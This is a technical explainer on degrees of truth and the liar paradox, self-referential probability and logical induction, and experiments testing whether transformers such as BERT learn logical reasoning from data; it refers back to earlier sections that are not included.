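Other commenters complained that Warrigal never explains what a partial truth value means. The degree of "Petr is young" depends on facts about Petr, but the degree of the liar sentence comes from an equation alone. We can therefore accept 1/2 as a consistent value without thinking that it measures anything.

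The commenter who raised the comparison with Kripke also pointed out that neither theory lets people state its own description of the liar. In Kripke's theory, nobody can truly assert that the liar lacks a truth value. In the fuzzy theory, nobody can assert that the liar's value is exactly 1/2, if "exactly" makes the claim completely false for every other value, because the claim's truth value would then jump at 1/2 instead of changing continuously.

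## Sharp predicates and quantifiers: where degrees of truth run into trouble

"The liar is exactly half true" is one of many claims whose degree of truth would jump. Another is "S is less than fully true", read strictly. It has degree 1 if S has any degree below 1, and degree 0 if S has degree 1. Now let a sentence make this claim about itself:

"This sentence is less than fully true."

No degree of truth from 0 to 1 fits the sentence "This sentence has a degree of truth below 1." If its degree is 1, its claim is completely false, so the degree should be 0. If its degree is below 1, even 0.999999, its claim is completely true, so the degree should be 1. Philosophers call this a revenge sentence because it recreates the paradox using the vocabulary of the proposed solution. "This sentence has truth value 0" fails in the same way, and a commenter on *Infinitesimally False* pointed out that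 adding more truth values doesn't help with it.

The theorem that gives the liar a consistent value requires degrees to change continuously, so the language must leave out "less than fully true", "exactly 0" and every other predicate whose value jumps. It can include steep continuous substitutes. For example, "S has degree 0" can be replaced by max(0, 1 − 100v), where v is the degree of S. This falls from 1 to 0 as v rises from 0 to 0.01. A sentence that applies this substitute to itself has degree 1/101, and steeper substitutes give degrees closer to 0. A reply to the commenter called the exclusion a real compromise, but a smaller one than many other theories need.

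### Is this Tarski's restriction again?

Tarski's hierarchy rests on a proof that a consistent classical language with enough self-reference cannot contain its own truth predicate. The theory of degrees keeps "true" in the language, but Tarski's restriction now applies to "fully true" instead, so we still need a second language, ordinary mathematics, to say that a sentence has degree exactly 1.

That restriction is smaller but not trivial. In this logic, a rule of inference is valid if it never leads from premises of degree 1 to a conclusion of lower degree, so the language lacks the notion that explains why its own rules are valid.

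In a LessWrong discussion, the researcher Abram Demski defended the exclusion by treating "true" as a vague word like "bald". We may not know how little hair makes someone bald, but we can say that if Jeff is bald, then Sid certainly is. Degrees of truth represent this ordering, and the threshold depends on context. On this view, the exact numbers are only a modelling device. A vague language cannot separate absolute truth from values very close to it, so it should have no predicate that does.

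John Wentworth rejected fuzzy truth values in the same discussion. A claim that a shop is 500 metres from a house may be roughly but not exactly right. For Wentworth, the useful quantity is the size of the error in metres, rather than a degree of truth. The word "large" has several meanings, and a single degree of truth does not show which one the speaker intended. A listener can instead assign probabilities to the possible meanings, even if no physical fact settles which one was intended.

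Wentworth's argument concerns ordinary words, and it does little to undermine the half-true liar, because the liar's problem is not an unclear meaning. One reply to Demski accepted that self-reference needs fuzzy values in some sense. But Wentworth's argument does weaken Demski's defence, which depends on "true" being vague in the way "bald" is. "Exactly false" also looks like a meaningful English phrase, and we can't ban it from English as we can from a formal language.

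### How "for some" brings the jump back

Even if vagueness justifies leaving out sharp predicates, a language with quantifiers can define a sharp predicate from continuous parts. In Łukasiewicz logic, the degree of truth of "for every n, A(n)" is the greatest lower bound of the degrees of A(1), A(2) and so on. The degree of "for some n, A(n)" is the least upper bound of those degrees, the smallest number that none of them exceeds.

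The sharper versions of the liar sentence supply the continuous parts. "S is not n-fold true" is the negation of n copies of S joined by the Łukasiewicz "and". If S has degree v, this negation has degree min(1, n(1 − v)).

| Degree of S | Not 1-fold true | Not 10-fold true | Not 100-fold true | For some n, not n-fold true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
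| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each fixed n, the degree changes continuously with v. In the last column, the degree jumps from 1 to 0 at v = 1, so "for some n, S is not n-fold true" means exactly "S is less than fully true".

Let R be the sentence "for some n, R is not n-fold true", and let v be its degree.

- If v = 1, then R is n-fold true to degree 1 for every n. Each "not n-fold true" has degree 0, so their least upper bound is 0, and v should be 0.
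- If v is below 1, choose a whole number n of at least 1/(1 − v). Then "R is not n-fold true" has degree 1, so v should be 1.

The solutions for fixed n, n/(n + 1), approach 1, but 1 is not a solution for R.

R needs arithmetic and a truth predicate as well as a quantifier, because the number of copies has to be a variable. In arithmetic, sentences can be coded as numbers, and a function can take n to the code of n copies of R. Applying the truth predicate to that code then gives a claim.

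### Consistent, but not about the ordinary numbers

Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, showed that it is still classical when we formulate it in Łukasiewicz logic. All purely arithmetical sentences are crisp, and only sentences with added vocabulary, such as a truth predicate, can have intermediate degrees of truth.

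Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, asked whether we can add a truth predicate for which "S is true" holds exactly when S does, for every sentence S. Běhounek and Haniková (2015), in *Set Theory and Arithmetic in Fuzzy Logic*, survey the answers:

- The resulting theory is consistent, even if proofs by induction may use the truth predicate.
- The standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on cannot be a model of it.
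- If truth must also commute with the connectives, the theory is contradictory. Commuting means, for instance, that for all sentences x and y, "x and y" is true exactly to the degree that x is true and y is true.

The first two results are compatible. R has no possible value over the standard numbers, but the axioms of arithmetic also have models with nonstandard numbers, which are larger than each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If n is nonstandard, "n copies of R" is not a real sentence, so the principle about truth doesn't apply to it and it may be untrue in the model. R can then have degree 1, because it is n-fold true for every standard n and the exception is a nonstandard n.

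This is the omega-inconsistency that Restall proved. If degrees are real numbers, the theory implies that R is 1-fold true, 2-fold true, 3-fold true and so on, but also that for some n it is not n-fold true. No finite set of these statements is contradictory, but they can't all hold if "number" has its ordinary meaning. Since sentences are coded as numbers, the theory's "all sentences" also covers things that are not sentences. Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Lukasiewicz, and Field*, concludes that the truth predicate ruins arithmetic as we intended it.

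Commuting turns this into an outright contradiction. R holds, so it is 1-fold true. If it is n-fold true, then by commuting it is also (n + 1)-fold true. By induction it is n-fold true for every n, which is what R denies. This argument applies induction to a formula about truth, and Smith notes that one could reply that "true" may not express a genuine property, in which case we shouldn't use it in induction. The reply avoids the contradiction but leaves the omega-inconsistency.

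Classical theories of truth can have the same defect. Vann McGee proved this in 1985, and Stern (2018), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a classical theory contains basic arithmetic and obeys four principles:

- If the theory proves S, it also proves "S is true".
- S and "not S" are never both true.
- If "if A, then B" and A are both true, so is B.
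- If A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true, so is "for every n, A(n)".

Any such theory is omega-inconsistent. McGee's sentence M states that if we keep putting "it is true that" in front of M, we eventually get something untrue. The theory proves M. By the first principle, it also proves "M is true", "it is true that M is true" and every later sentence in the series, even though M states that at least one of them is untrue.

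M causes no trouble in Łukasiewicz logic. "S is true" has the same degree as S, so repeating "is true" doesn't change the degree, and M has the same equation as the liar, v = 1 − v. R causes trouble because each further copy joined by "and" lowers any degree between 0 and 1.

### Using a premise twice

The falling degrees that make R paradoxical also block Curry's paradox. The classical proof uses Curry's half-true sentence twice, and two copies joined by "and" have degree 0. Since the proof then starts from a premise of degree 0, its conclusion can have any degree.

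Łukasiewicz logic gives up contraction, the rule that takes us from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". Smith shows how much ordinary reasoning depends on it. We normally suppose A, use it as often as we like to derive B, and conclude "if A then B". Anyone who reasons this way accepts contraction, so without it we have to restrict either the reuse of suppositions or this method of proving conditionals.

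A common form of proof by contradiction, which concludes "not A" when A implies "not A", also fails. For the liar sentence L, "if L then not L" has degree 1, but "not L" has only degree 1/2.

The loss is limited, because a fully true premise stays fully true however many times we use it, so we can reuse whatever we have already proved. We can also safely reuse crisp suppositions, so proofs in arithmetic stay as they are. But before reasoning classically about a sentence that mentions truth, we would have to show that it is crisp.

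Giving up contraction is not enough to avoid Curry's paradox if there are finitely many truth values. With the values 0, 1/2 and 1, two uses of a half-true premise give 0, so a third use makes no difference and we can merge three uses into two. Bacon (2011) describes in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency* how Moh Shaw-Kwei used this in 1954. The sentence "if this sentence is true, then if this sentence is true, then 1 = 2" again proves that 1 = 2, and longer versions do the same for any larger finite number of values.

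Infinitely many values stop all of these, but Bacon combines them into a single sentence: "for some n, n uses of this sentence prove that 1 = 2". Here "n uses prove" abbreviates a conditional with n nested ifs. Its degree is min(1, n(1 − v)), the same as that of "not n-fold true", so this is R in another form. Bacon can prove it without contraction:

1. By the definition of R, if R, then for some n, n uses of R prove that 1 = 2.
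2. So for some n, if R, then n uses of R prove that 1 = 2.
3. One more "if R" makes n + 1 uses, so for some n, n uses of R prove that 1 = 2.
4. That is R itself, which we have now proved.

Yet for each particular n, we can refute the claim that n uses of R prove 1 = 2. R is itself proved, so if the claim were true, we could derive 1 = 2.

Bacon blames step 2, which moves "for some n" outside the conditional. Łukasiewicz logic allows this because a "for some n" statement can have degree 1 even when no single n gives degree 1. Suppose A has degree 1/2 and B(n) has degree 1/2 − 1/(n + 2). Then "if A then B(n)" has degree 1 − 1/(n + 2). This is below 1 for every n, but its least upper bound is 1. With the Gödel conditional, the least upper bound is only 1/2, so the step fails.

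Bacon identifies two weaker logics in which step 2 is not derivable. The first drops the law that, of any two sentences, at least one implies the other. The second keeps that law but drops double negation. Bacon leaves open whether either can support a truth predicate over the standard numbers.

### Field's conditional and "definitely"

Hartry Field keeps the standard numbers and the principle about truth, but changes the conditional. The version in *Revisionism Revisited* (Field, 2025) assigns degrees to conditionals in stages, each applying the Łukasiewicz rule to the degrees from the stage before. After infinitely many stages, each conditional gets the lower limit of its earlier degrees, and the process continues from there. With suitable starting values, the degrees of sentences without quantifiers never change, so Łukasiewicz logic still holds for those sentences.

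R has degree 0 at the start of each infinite run of stages and degree 1 at every later stage of that run. At the k-th stage, only an n of at least k makes R true, so at the end of the run no number makes it true and its degree returns to 0. Field's theory asserts only sentences whose degree is 1 at all the stages that keep recurring, so it asserts neither R nor "not R".

It asserts "R or not R", because at every stage one half or the other has degree 1. But adding either half as an axiom gives a contradiction, which Field considers a philosophical drawback. Some familiar laws also need extra clauses, such as the law that lets us swap A and B in "if A, then if B then C".

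Another drawback is that Field needs a reading of "all" stronger than "there is no exception" to keep the law that if everything is either B or not A, then all As are B. This reading repeatedly applies the operator "A, and if 1 = 1 then A", which makes a difference only for unsettled sentences like R. Field argues that it preserves ordinary reasoning best, but does not expect a complete set of axioms for the theory.

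Field's earlier work also uses an operator "definitely" to say what is wrong with the liar. With Łukasiewicz degrees, "definitely A" can mean "A, and it is not the case that if A then not A", which is equivalent to "A is twofold true". The liar is then definitely true to degree 0, so we can truly say that it is not definitely true. But "this sentence is not definitely true" is then the twofold liar, with degree 2/3, and to describe it truly we need "not definitely definitely true". Each new operator allows a new liar, which takes a stronger operator to describe, so a hierarchy of operators within one language replaces Tarski's hierarchy of languages. If we try to cover all levels with "for some n, not definitely true n times over", the jump returns.

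Smith raises a more basic objection. If an intermediate value means that a sentence is not yet true or false, it marks the lack of a truth value, and it is unclear how that lack could come in many degrees. Field suggests that it is a fuzzy matter which values are high enough to count as true, but Smith finds this suggestion unexplained.

### Other repairs

Elia Zardini's 2011 theory gives up contraction and changes the quantifiers. It treats "for some x" as an infinite Łukasiewicz "or", whose degree is the sum of the degrees of all the instances, capped at 1. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-Models*, report that other logicians found an error in Zardini's consistency proof and derived a contradiction from the theory once it included enough arithmetic to code its sentences.

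Fjellstad and Olsen raise a further problem for the degree interpretation, one that needs no arithmetic. Let V be the sentence "it is not the case that, for some x, V is true", where x does not occur in "V is true". If V has a degree above 0, infinitely many copies of that degree add up to more than 1, so "for some x, V is true" has degree 1 and V should have degree 0. If V has degree 0, the sum is 0 and V should have degree 1. Zardini's rules allow such vacuous quantifiers. Banning them would exclude V but would not prevent the contradiction that comes from arithmetic.

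*Infinitesimally False* proposes keeping the Łukasiewicz connectives and adding truth values infinitely close to 1. "For some n" then ranges only up to H, a number larger than every ordinary whole number. R's equation becomes v = H(1 − v), whose solution, H/(H + 1), is infinitesimally less than 1.

The post also gives two reasons this may fail. If quantifiers stop at H, sums may be defined only up to H, and the theory is no longer Peano arithmetic. The theory for each H may also express truth only for theories with a smaller H, which would create a hierarchy like Tarski's.

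## Probabilities for sentences about one's own beliefs

Theories of degrees of truth let a sentence be partly true. Another approach keeps every sentence either true or false, and only a reasoner's confidence in it varies continuously. The counterpart of the liar sentence is then about confidence instead of truth, as in "my probability for this sentence is below 30%".

This sentence has an ordinary truth value. It is true if the reasoner assigns it 29%, and false if the reasoner assigns it 30% or more. But a reasoner that knows its own probabilities runs into a problem. If it notices that it assigns 29%, it can see that the sentence is true and that it should assign 100% instead, but once it does, it can see that the sentence is false.

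Most proposals keep the laws of probability, although ignoring them would be one way to avoid the paradox. A model is an interpretation of the language that makes all the accepted axioms true. Probabilities are coherent if we can spread a total weight of 1 over the models so that each sentence's probability is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Since every model is classical, "S or not S" always has probability 1, and "S and S" always has the same probability as S. Only the first of these laws holds in Łukasiewicz logic.

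### The reflection principle

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász combined coherence with a form of self-knowledge in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They wrote it after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* summarises the result by saying that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function P.

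The draft requires a reflection principle for every sentence S, including sentences that mention P, and for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

The part in quotation marks is a sentence the reasoner can consider, and the rest describes the reasoner from outside. A reasoner that assigns S a probability of 0.42 is certain that this probability lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and also between 0.4199 and 0.4201.

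The principle holds in only one direction. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* uses the sentence G, defined as "P(G) < 1", to show why we can't add the converse, which would make every such certainty correct.

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1. By the principle, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is below 1.
2. That is what G states, so P(G) is 1. This contradicts the supposition, so P(G) must be 1.
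3. The reasoner is therefore certain of G, which states that P(G) is below 1. By the converse, P(G) is below 1, which is a contradiction.

Without the converse, the argument stops after step 2. G then has probability 1 but is false, so the reasoner is certain of a false sentence. Its error about P(G) is smaller than any ordinary fraction, because the principle also makes it certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. G and all these bounds can be true together only in models with nonstandard numbers, as with the sentence R in the theory of degrees.

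The result is less strange for thresholds below 1. Let H be the sentence "P(H) < 0.3". If P(H) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, which leaves only P(H) = 0.3.

This value is possible because the inequalities are strict. Any interval with 0.3 strictly inside it includes values on both sides of 0.3, so the reasoner can't use the principle to determine on which side its probability lies. In Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the reasoner gives a 30% chance to being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance to being a tiny bit over. If the principle used "≤" instead of "<", it would also apply to the interval from 0.3 to 1. The reasoner would then be certain that P(H) is at least 0.3, and therefore that H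 is false, so it would give H probability 0.

### Why such probabilities exist

The existence proof shows that some assignment of probabilities describes itself correctly. Each coherent assignment has a corresponding collection, which contains every coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to all the statements of the form "a < P(S) < b" that are true of the original. A solution is an assignment that belongs to its own collection.

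For H, a guess below 0.3 leads only to assignments with P(H) = 1, and a guess above 0.3 only to those with P(H) = 0. A guess of exactly 0.3 leaves open whether P(H) is below 0.3, so its collection includes every value from 0 to 1. On a graph of new values against guesses, a vertical line at 0.3 joins the two flat pieces and crosses the diagonal, where the new value equals the guess. Replacing "<" by "≤" would remove that line and leave a jump across the diagonal, so no guess would equal its new value.

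The proof uses Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's because one guess leads to many assignments, and Kakutani's theorem covers functions whose values are sets. The set of possible guesses is nonempty, closed and compact, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of closed and bounded. It is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The assignments that a guess leads to form a nonempty, convex set too, and the function's graph contains all its limit points, as the vertical line illustrates. These conditions guarantee at least one solution.

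### Objections to the principle

The proof shows that a solution exists, but no computer program can calculate one, even approximately. A reply in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* points out that no program that always halts can give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a value above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a value below 1/2. Any coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 does both, so it can't be computed, whether or not it satisfies reflection.

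A commenter worried that a one-way principle is empty, because a reasoner could satisfy it by being certain of every statement about its probabilities. A coherent reasoner cannot do this, because no model makes P(S) both below and above 0.5. The principle also implies a weak converse, that if the reasoner gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(S) ≤ b", that statement is true. Asked whether closed intervals would allow a full two-way principle, one of the draft's authors replied that they had tried them "a fair bit" without success.

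Another commenter found that the main theorem was trivial as first stated, because it covered only sentences that don't mention P. The proof already covered the larger language, so only the statement needed correcting.

The reasoner also cannot be certain that it obeys the reflection principle. If it were, it could repeat steps 1 and 2 itself and become certain that P(G) is 1. It would then be certain that G is false, although it is already certain that G is true.

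The principle can also fail to guide decisions. Suppose J is the sentence "P(J) < 0.1", and J has probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 if J is false and nothing otherwise, while option B always pays 5. A is therefore worth 9 on average. But a commenter described probabilities that satisfy the principle and still lead the reasoner to choose B. The reasoner is certain that it will choose B, and believes that if it did choose A, J would probably be true. The principle allows this belief because it doesn't constrain beliefs conditional on an event of probability zero.

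Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, shows that the Gaifman condition fails for G. The condition requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, 2, …, n has it. The reasoner is certain that P(G) is below 1, and therefore that P(G) is at most 1 − 1/(n + 1) for some n. Yet it gives this inequality probability 0 for every ordinary n.

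### A market in sentences

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give a computable algorithm, but its guarantees hold only in the long run. They treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 70 cents. Each day, the prices change and a background theorem prover publishes more theorems.

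A trader has a strategy each day for buying and selling at these prices. It is efficient if each day's strategy can be computed in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the day's number. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

Each trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit every day, whatever the market did, from the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.8", with a new copy for each day. The trader would buy one share at any price below 0.8 and sell one at 0.8 or above. At a price below 0.8 the sentence is true, so the trader gains more than 20 cents. At 0.8 or above it is false, so the trader keeps at least 80 cents for a worthless share.

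With continuous orders, the market can protect itself. Garrabrant and colleagues use the rule

new price = clip(price + number of shares ordered)

where clip is the clipped line from the earlier networks and a sale counts as a negative order. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at a price of $1 and sells only at a price of $0, so it can't gain. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the orders are continuous. The trader in the example has none, because its order pushes every price below 0.8 up to 1 and every other price down to 0. A trader that orders 10 · (0.8 − price) shares has a fixed point at 0.8, where it orders nothing.

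The algorithm combines efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into a single large trader. It then searches for prices close enough to the fixed point that the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 over all days.

### Why the price converges to the threshold

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each day's sentence is "today's price of this sentence is below p", the prices converge to p. With p = 0.8, one trader buys a full share if the price is below 0.79, a smaller fraction as the price rises toward 0.8, and nothing at 0.8 or above. Every share it buys pays $1, because the sentence is true whenever the price is below 0.8. If the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would have no limit, even if it waited for each share to pay out before buying the next. So the price is below 0.79 on only finitely many days. Similarly,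 a trader that sells above 0.81 ensures that the price is above 0.81 on only finitely many days. The same argument works for bounds as close to 0.8 as we like, so the prices converge to 0.8.

These traders don't determine which side of 0.8 the price falls on. But an efficient trader that could predict that the sentence was noticeably more than 80% likely to be true would buy at about 80 cents and profit on average, so the sentence looks about 80% likely to such traders. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a high-precision brain scanner asking how likely you think you are to assign the claim less than 80% at 10 tomorrow morning.

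A logical inductor also learns to describe its own current prices, with a margin of error that shrinks over time. But these results concern long sequences of sentences and don't guarantee accuracy for a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it converges.

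### Trusting one's future beliefs

The probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence approaches the probability it expects to assign later, but this alone doesn't mean that it trusts its later judgement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives a sentence probability 0.5 and expects to assign it 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The average of the probabilities it expects to assign later is also 0.5, yet it believes that its later judgement will be wrong.

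A natural definition of trust is that a reasoner who learns that it will later give a sentence S a probability above p should now give S a probability of at least p. This fails for the sentence "my later probability for this sentence is below p". If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be above p, it knows the sentence is false and should now give it probability 0.

Logical inductors satisfy a version with a continuous threshold. Let w be 0 if the later probability is at most p, and let it rise linearly to 1 over a short interval of length δ above p. Then, with an error that tends to zero,

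expected value of (truth of S) · w ≥ p · expected value of w

where the truth of S is 1 or 0. Because w rises gradually, it reveals the later probability only to limited precision. If a logical inductor learns that its later probability for a paradoxical sentence with threshold 0.5 will be exactly 0.5, it gives the sentence a very low probability. If it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it answers roughly 0.5.

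### Should a rational person be incoherent?

The philosopher Michael Caie draws the opposite conclusion from these sentences and gives up the requirement that probabilities be coherent. Let π be the sentence "my probability for π is less than 1/2". People who always know their own probabilities can't have a coherent probability for π, for the reason given at the start.

Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) also attacks an accuracy argument, on which probabilities should be coherent because coherent ones represent the world best. For π, we can measure inaccuracy by the sum of the squared errors in x, the probability of π, and y, the probability of "not π". If the probabilities are coherent, so that y = 1 − x, the smallest total error is 0.5, at x = 0.5, where π is false. The incoherent probabilities x = 0.5 and y = 1 have a total error of only 0.25. The usual argument assumes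 that the facts stay fixed as the probabilities change, but changing x can change whether π is true.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Michael Caie*, argues that coherence is not to blame for the failure of self-knowledge, and that Caie's accuracy criterion depends on how we measure error and conflicts with betting arguments. In the example, this conflict arises because someone with probabilities of 0.5 and 1 would pay $1.50 for two bets that together always return $1. These incoherent probabilities don't bring self-knowledge either, since they assign 0.5 to the false claim that x is below 1/2.

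Campbell-Moore's thesis, *Self-referential probability* (2016), relates such sentences to real situations in which confidence affects the outcome. Campbell-Moore also suggests that people should not bet according to their probabilities in these cases, which would weaken the betting argument. Bowen's *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021) argues for suspending judgement on π. Caie's *Belief and Indeterminacy* (2012) proposes that when it is indeterminate whether a claim holds, it should also be indeterminate whether a rational agent believes it.

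### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore argues that banning these sentences would exclude ordinary speech. Suppose a candidate named Smith says during the campaign that he gives a low probability to every statement the next Prime Minister makes that day. If Smith wins, his remark applies to itself, though its wording doesn't show this.

Campbell-Moore instead extends Kripke's method of assigning truth values in stages to a set of possible worlds, where each world has its own probabilities for all the worlds. At each stage, a sentence may be true, false or undecided in a world. "S has probability at least a" becomes true in a world once that world's probabilities for the worlds where S is true add up to at least a. It becomes false once that world's probabilities for the worlds where S is false add up to more than 1 − a.

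Suppose there are three equally probable worlds, and S is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. The probability of S is then the range from 1/3 to 2/3, so "S has probability at least 0.3" is true, "S has probability at least 0.7" is false and "S has probability at least 0.5" is undecided. The process continues until a further stage changes nothing. Ordinary sentences end with a single probability, but π remains undecided in every world, so its probability is the range from 0 to 1.

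Self-knowledge is consistent in this system if we state it with a truth predicate. The principle is then that if it is *true* that S has probability at least a, the reasoner is certain that it does. For π, no informative claim of this kind becomes true, so the paradoxical argument can't start. The system also uses only the standard numbers and can satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition.

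The drawback is that some logical truths no longer have probability 1. If L is the liar sentence, "L or not L" is undecided, although "0 = 0 or L" has probability 1. Campbell-Moore then makes the outer language classical by treating everything undecided as not true. Someone using that language asserts that the liar is not true. This is what the liar states, so they assert a sentence that they also describe as not true.

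### Probabilities compared with degrees of truth

In the table, "probability" means a value that the reflection principle allows. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse "this sentence is probably true", the probabilistic counterpart of the truth-teller.

| Sentence about truth | Consistent degrees | Sentence about probability | Consistent probabilities |
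|---|---|---|---|
| "This is false" | 1/2 | "My probability for this is below 1/2" | 1/2 |
| "This is true" | All from 0 to 1 | "My probability for this is above 1/2" | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| "This is less than fully true" | None | "My probability for this is below 1" | 1, but the sentence is false |

Both approaches obtain their solutions from fixed-point theorems, but they handle discontinuity differently. The theory of degrees restricts the language, because a single discontinuous predicate can leave a sentence without a value. The reflection principle allows such predicates but makes the reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities inexact. Logical induction restricts the traders, because a market can be exploited by traders whose orders change discontinuously with prices.

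The probabilistic approach therefore keeps classical proof, including the repeated use of a premise that Łukasiewicz logic gives up, but it doesn't give the reasoner a truth predicate. Christiano and colleagues' draft presents Tarski's theorem as partly an artefact of demanding infinite precision, yet a sentence with probability 1 can still be false, as G is. The original liar sentence, which mentions truth rather than confidence, still can't be stated in the language.

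Generalisations over all numbers remain difficult too. A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain, as n grows, that on day n no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has length f(n) or less, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But its probability that no such proof of any length exists stays below 1, because the axioms can't rule out a nonstandard number that codes such a proof.

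The theory of degrees can't state that the liar is exactly half true. A reasoner that obeys the reflection principle can correctly state that its probability for H is exactly 0.3, but it can't be certain of this. If it were certain, it would know that H is false, and its probability for H would be 0.

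## Experiments that train networks on logic problems from answers alone

The proofs about gates and attention use weights chosen by hand. To see whether training finds such weights, researchers generate many logic problems, train a network on them with their correct answers, and test it on new problems. In the experiments described here, the network answers in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps, and, unless noted otherwise, learns only from final answers.

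### RuleTaker

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson reported encouraging early results in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). Each problem had up to 16 facts and 9 rules in simple English, followed by a statement to judge true or false. For example, "Bob is green" follows from "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". Deriving it takes two rules in sequence, so the question has depth 2. Statements that didn't follow from the facts and rules counted as false.

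RuleTaker was made by training RoBERTa, a transformer that had already learned from ordinary text, on logic problems. It scored 99% on new problems. A version trained on questions up to depth 3 still scored 97.6% at depth 5.

A version of the model trained only at depth 0, where the text states every true answer directly, was perfect on such questions but scored 11% at depth 5, far worse than guessing. It had learned to answer "false" whenever the text didn't contain the statement, and the correct answer to most depth-5 questions was "true". Clark and colleagues also took true statements and deleted from the text a sentence that every proof needed. The answer should then always change to "false", but the model's answer did so only 81% of the time. They left open whether the model was reasoning.

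### SimpleLogic and a hand-built BERT

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stricter test. Its SimpleLogic problems contain 5 to 30 basic claims such as "Alice is happy", built from a list of 150 adjectives whose meanings play no role. Some claims are given as facts. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, and there are at most four times as many rules as claims. The network must decide whether one particular claim follows, which takes up to six steps. The problems don't use "or" or "not", so forward chaining always finds the answer.

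Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT, an earlier transformer of the same type as RoBERTa, could represent a perfect solution. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer puts the text into a standard format and each later layer does one step of forward chaining. Suppose Alice is kind, kind people are calm, and calm people are wise. The second layer marks "calm" as proved, and the third marks "wise". The last layer also checks whether the claim in question has been proved.

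With n layers, this network solves every problem of depth up to n − 2. BERT has twelve layers, so it can solve problems of depth up to ten, and the hand-built version reached 100% accuracy on them.

### The same problems, sampled in two ways

Training needs a sample of problems, and choosing uniformly among all possible problems doesn't work, because over 99.99% of them have 30 claims and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods:

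- **Rule-first** sampling chooses the numbers of claims, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then computes the answer by forward chaining.
- **Label-first** sampling makes each claim true or false at random, and then chooses facts and rules that agree with those labels.

Both methods can produce every SimpleLogic problem, but with different frequencies. Each dataset had 560,000 problems, with 80,000 for each depth from 0 to 6. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training.

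| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Label-first variant | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

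BERT did well only on the type of data it had trained on, whereas a network that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on both datasets, since the rules of logic don't depend on how we sample problems. Training BERT on both datasets didn't solve this. Accuracy at depth 6 fell to little better than guessing on the variant in the last row, which differs from label-first sampling only in that its problems tend to have more alternative proofs.

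### Statistical features

Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to statistical features, properties of a problem that help predict the answer without proving it. One such feature is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more claims provable but never fewer, so a claim is more likely to be provable when there are many rules. In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80, so a network could get most of the 80-rule problems right by always answering "true".

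To test whether BERT used the number of rules, they built a balanced rule-first dataset, in which half the answers were "true" for each number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the BERT trained on the original data scored 88.3% on the balanced data. A BERT trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-first problems, up from 57.3%. The number of rules therefore explains part of the failure, but accuracy remained far below the 95.5% that BERT had reached on the type of data it was trained on.

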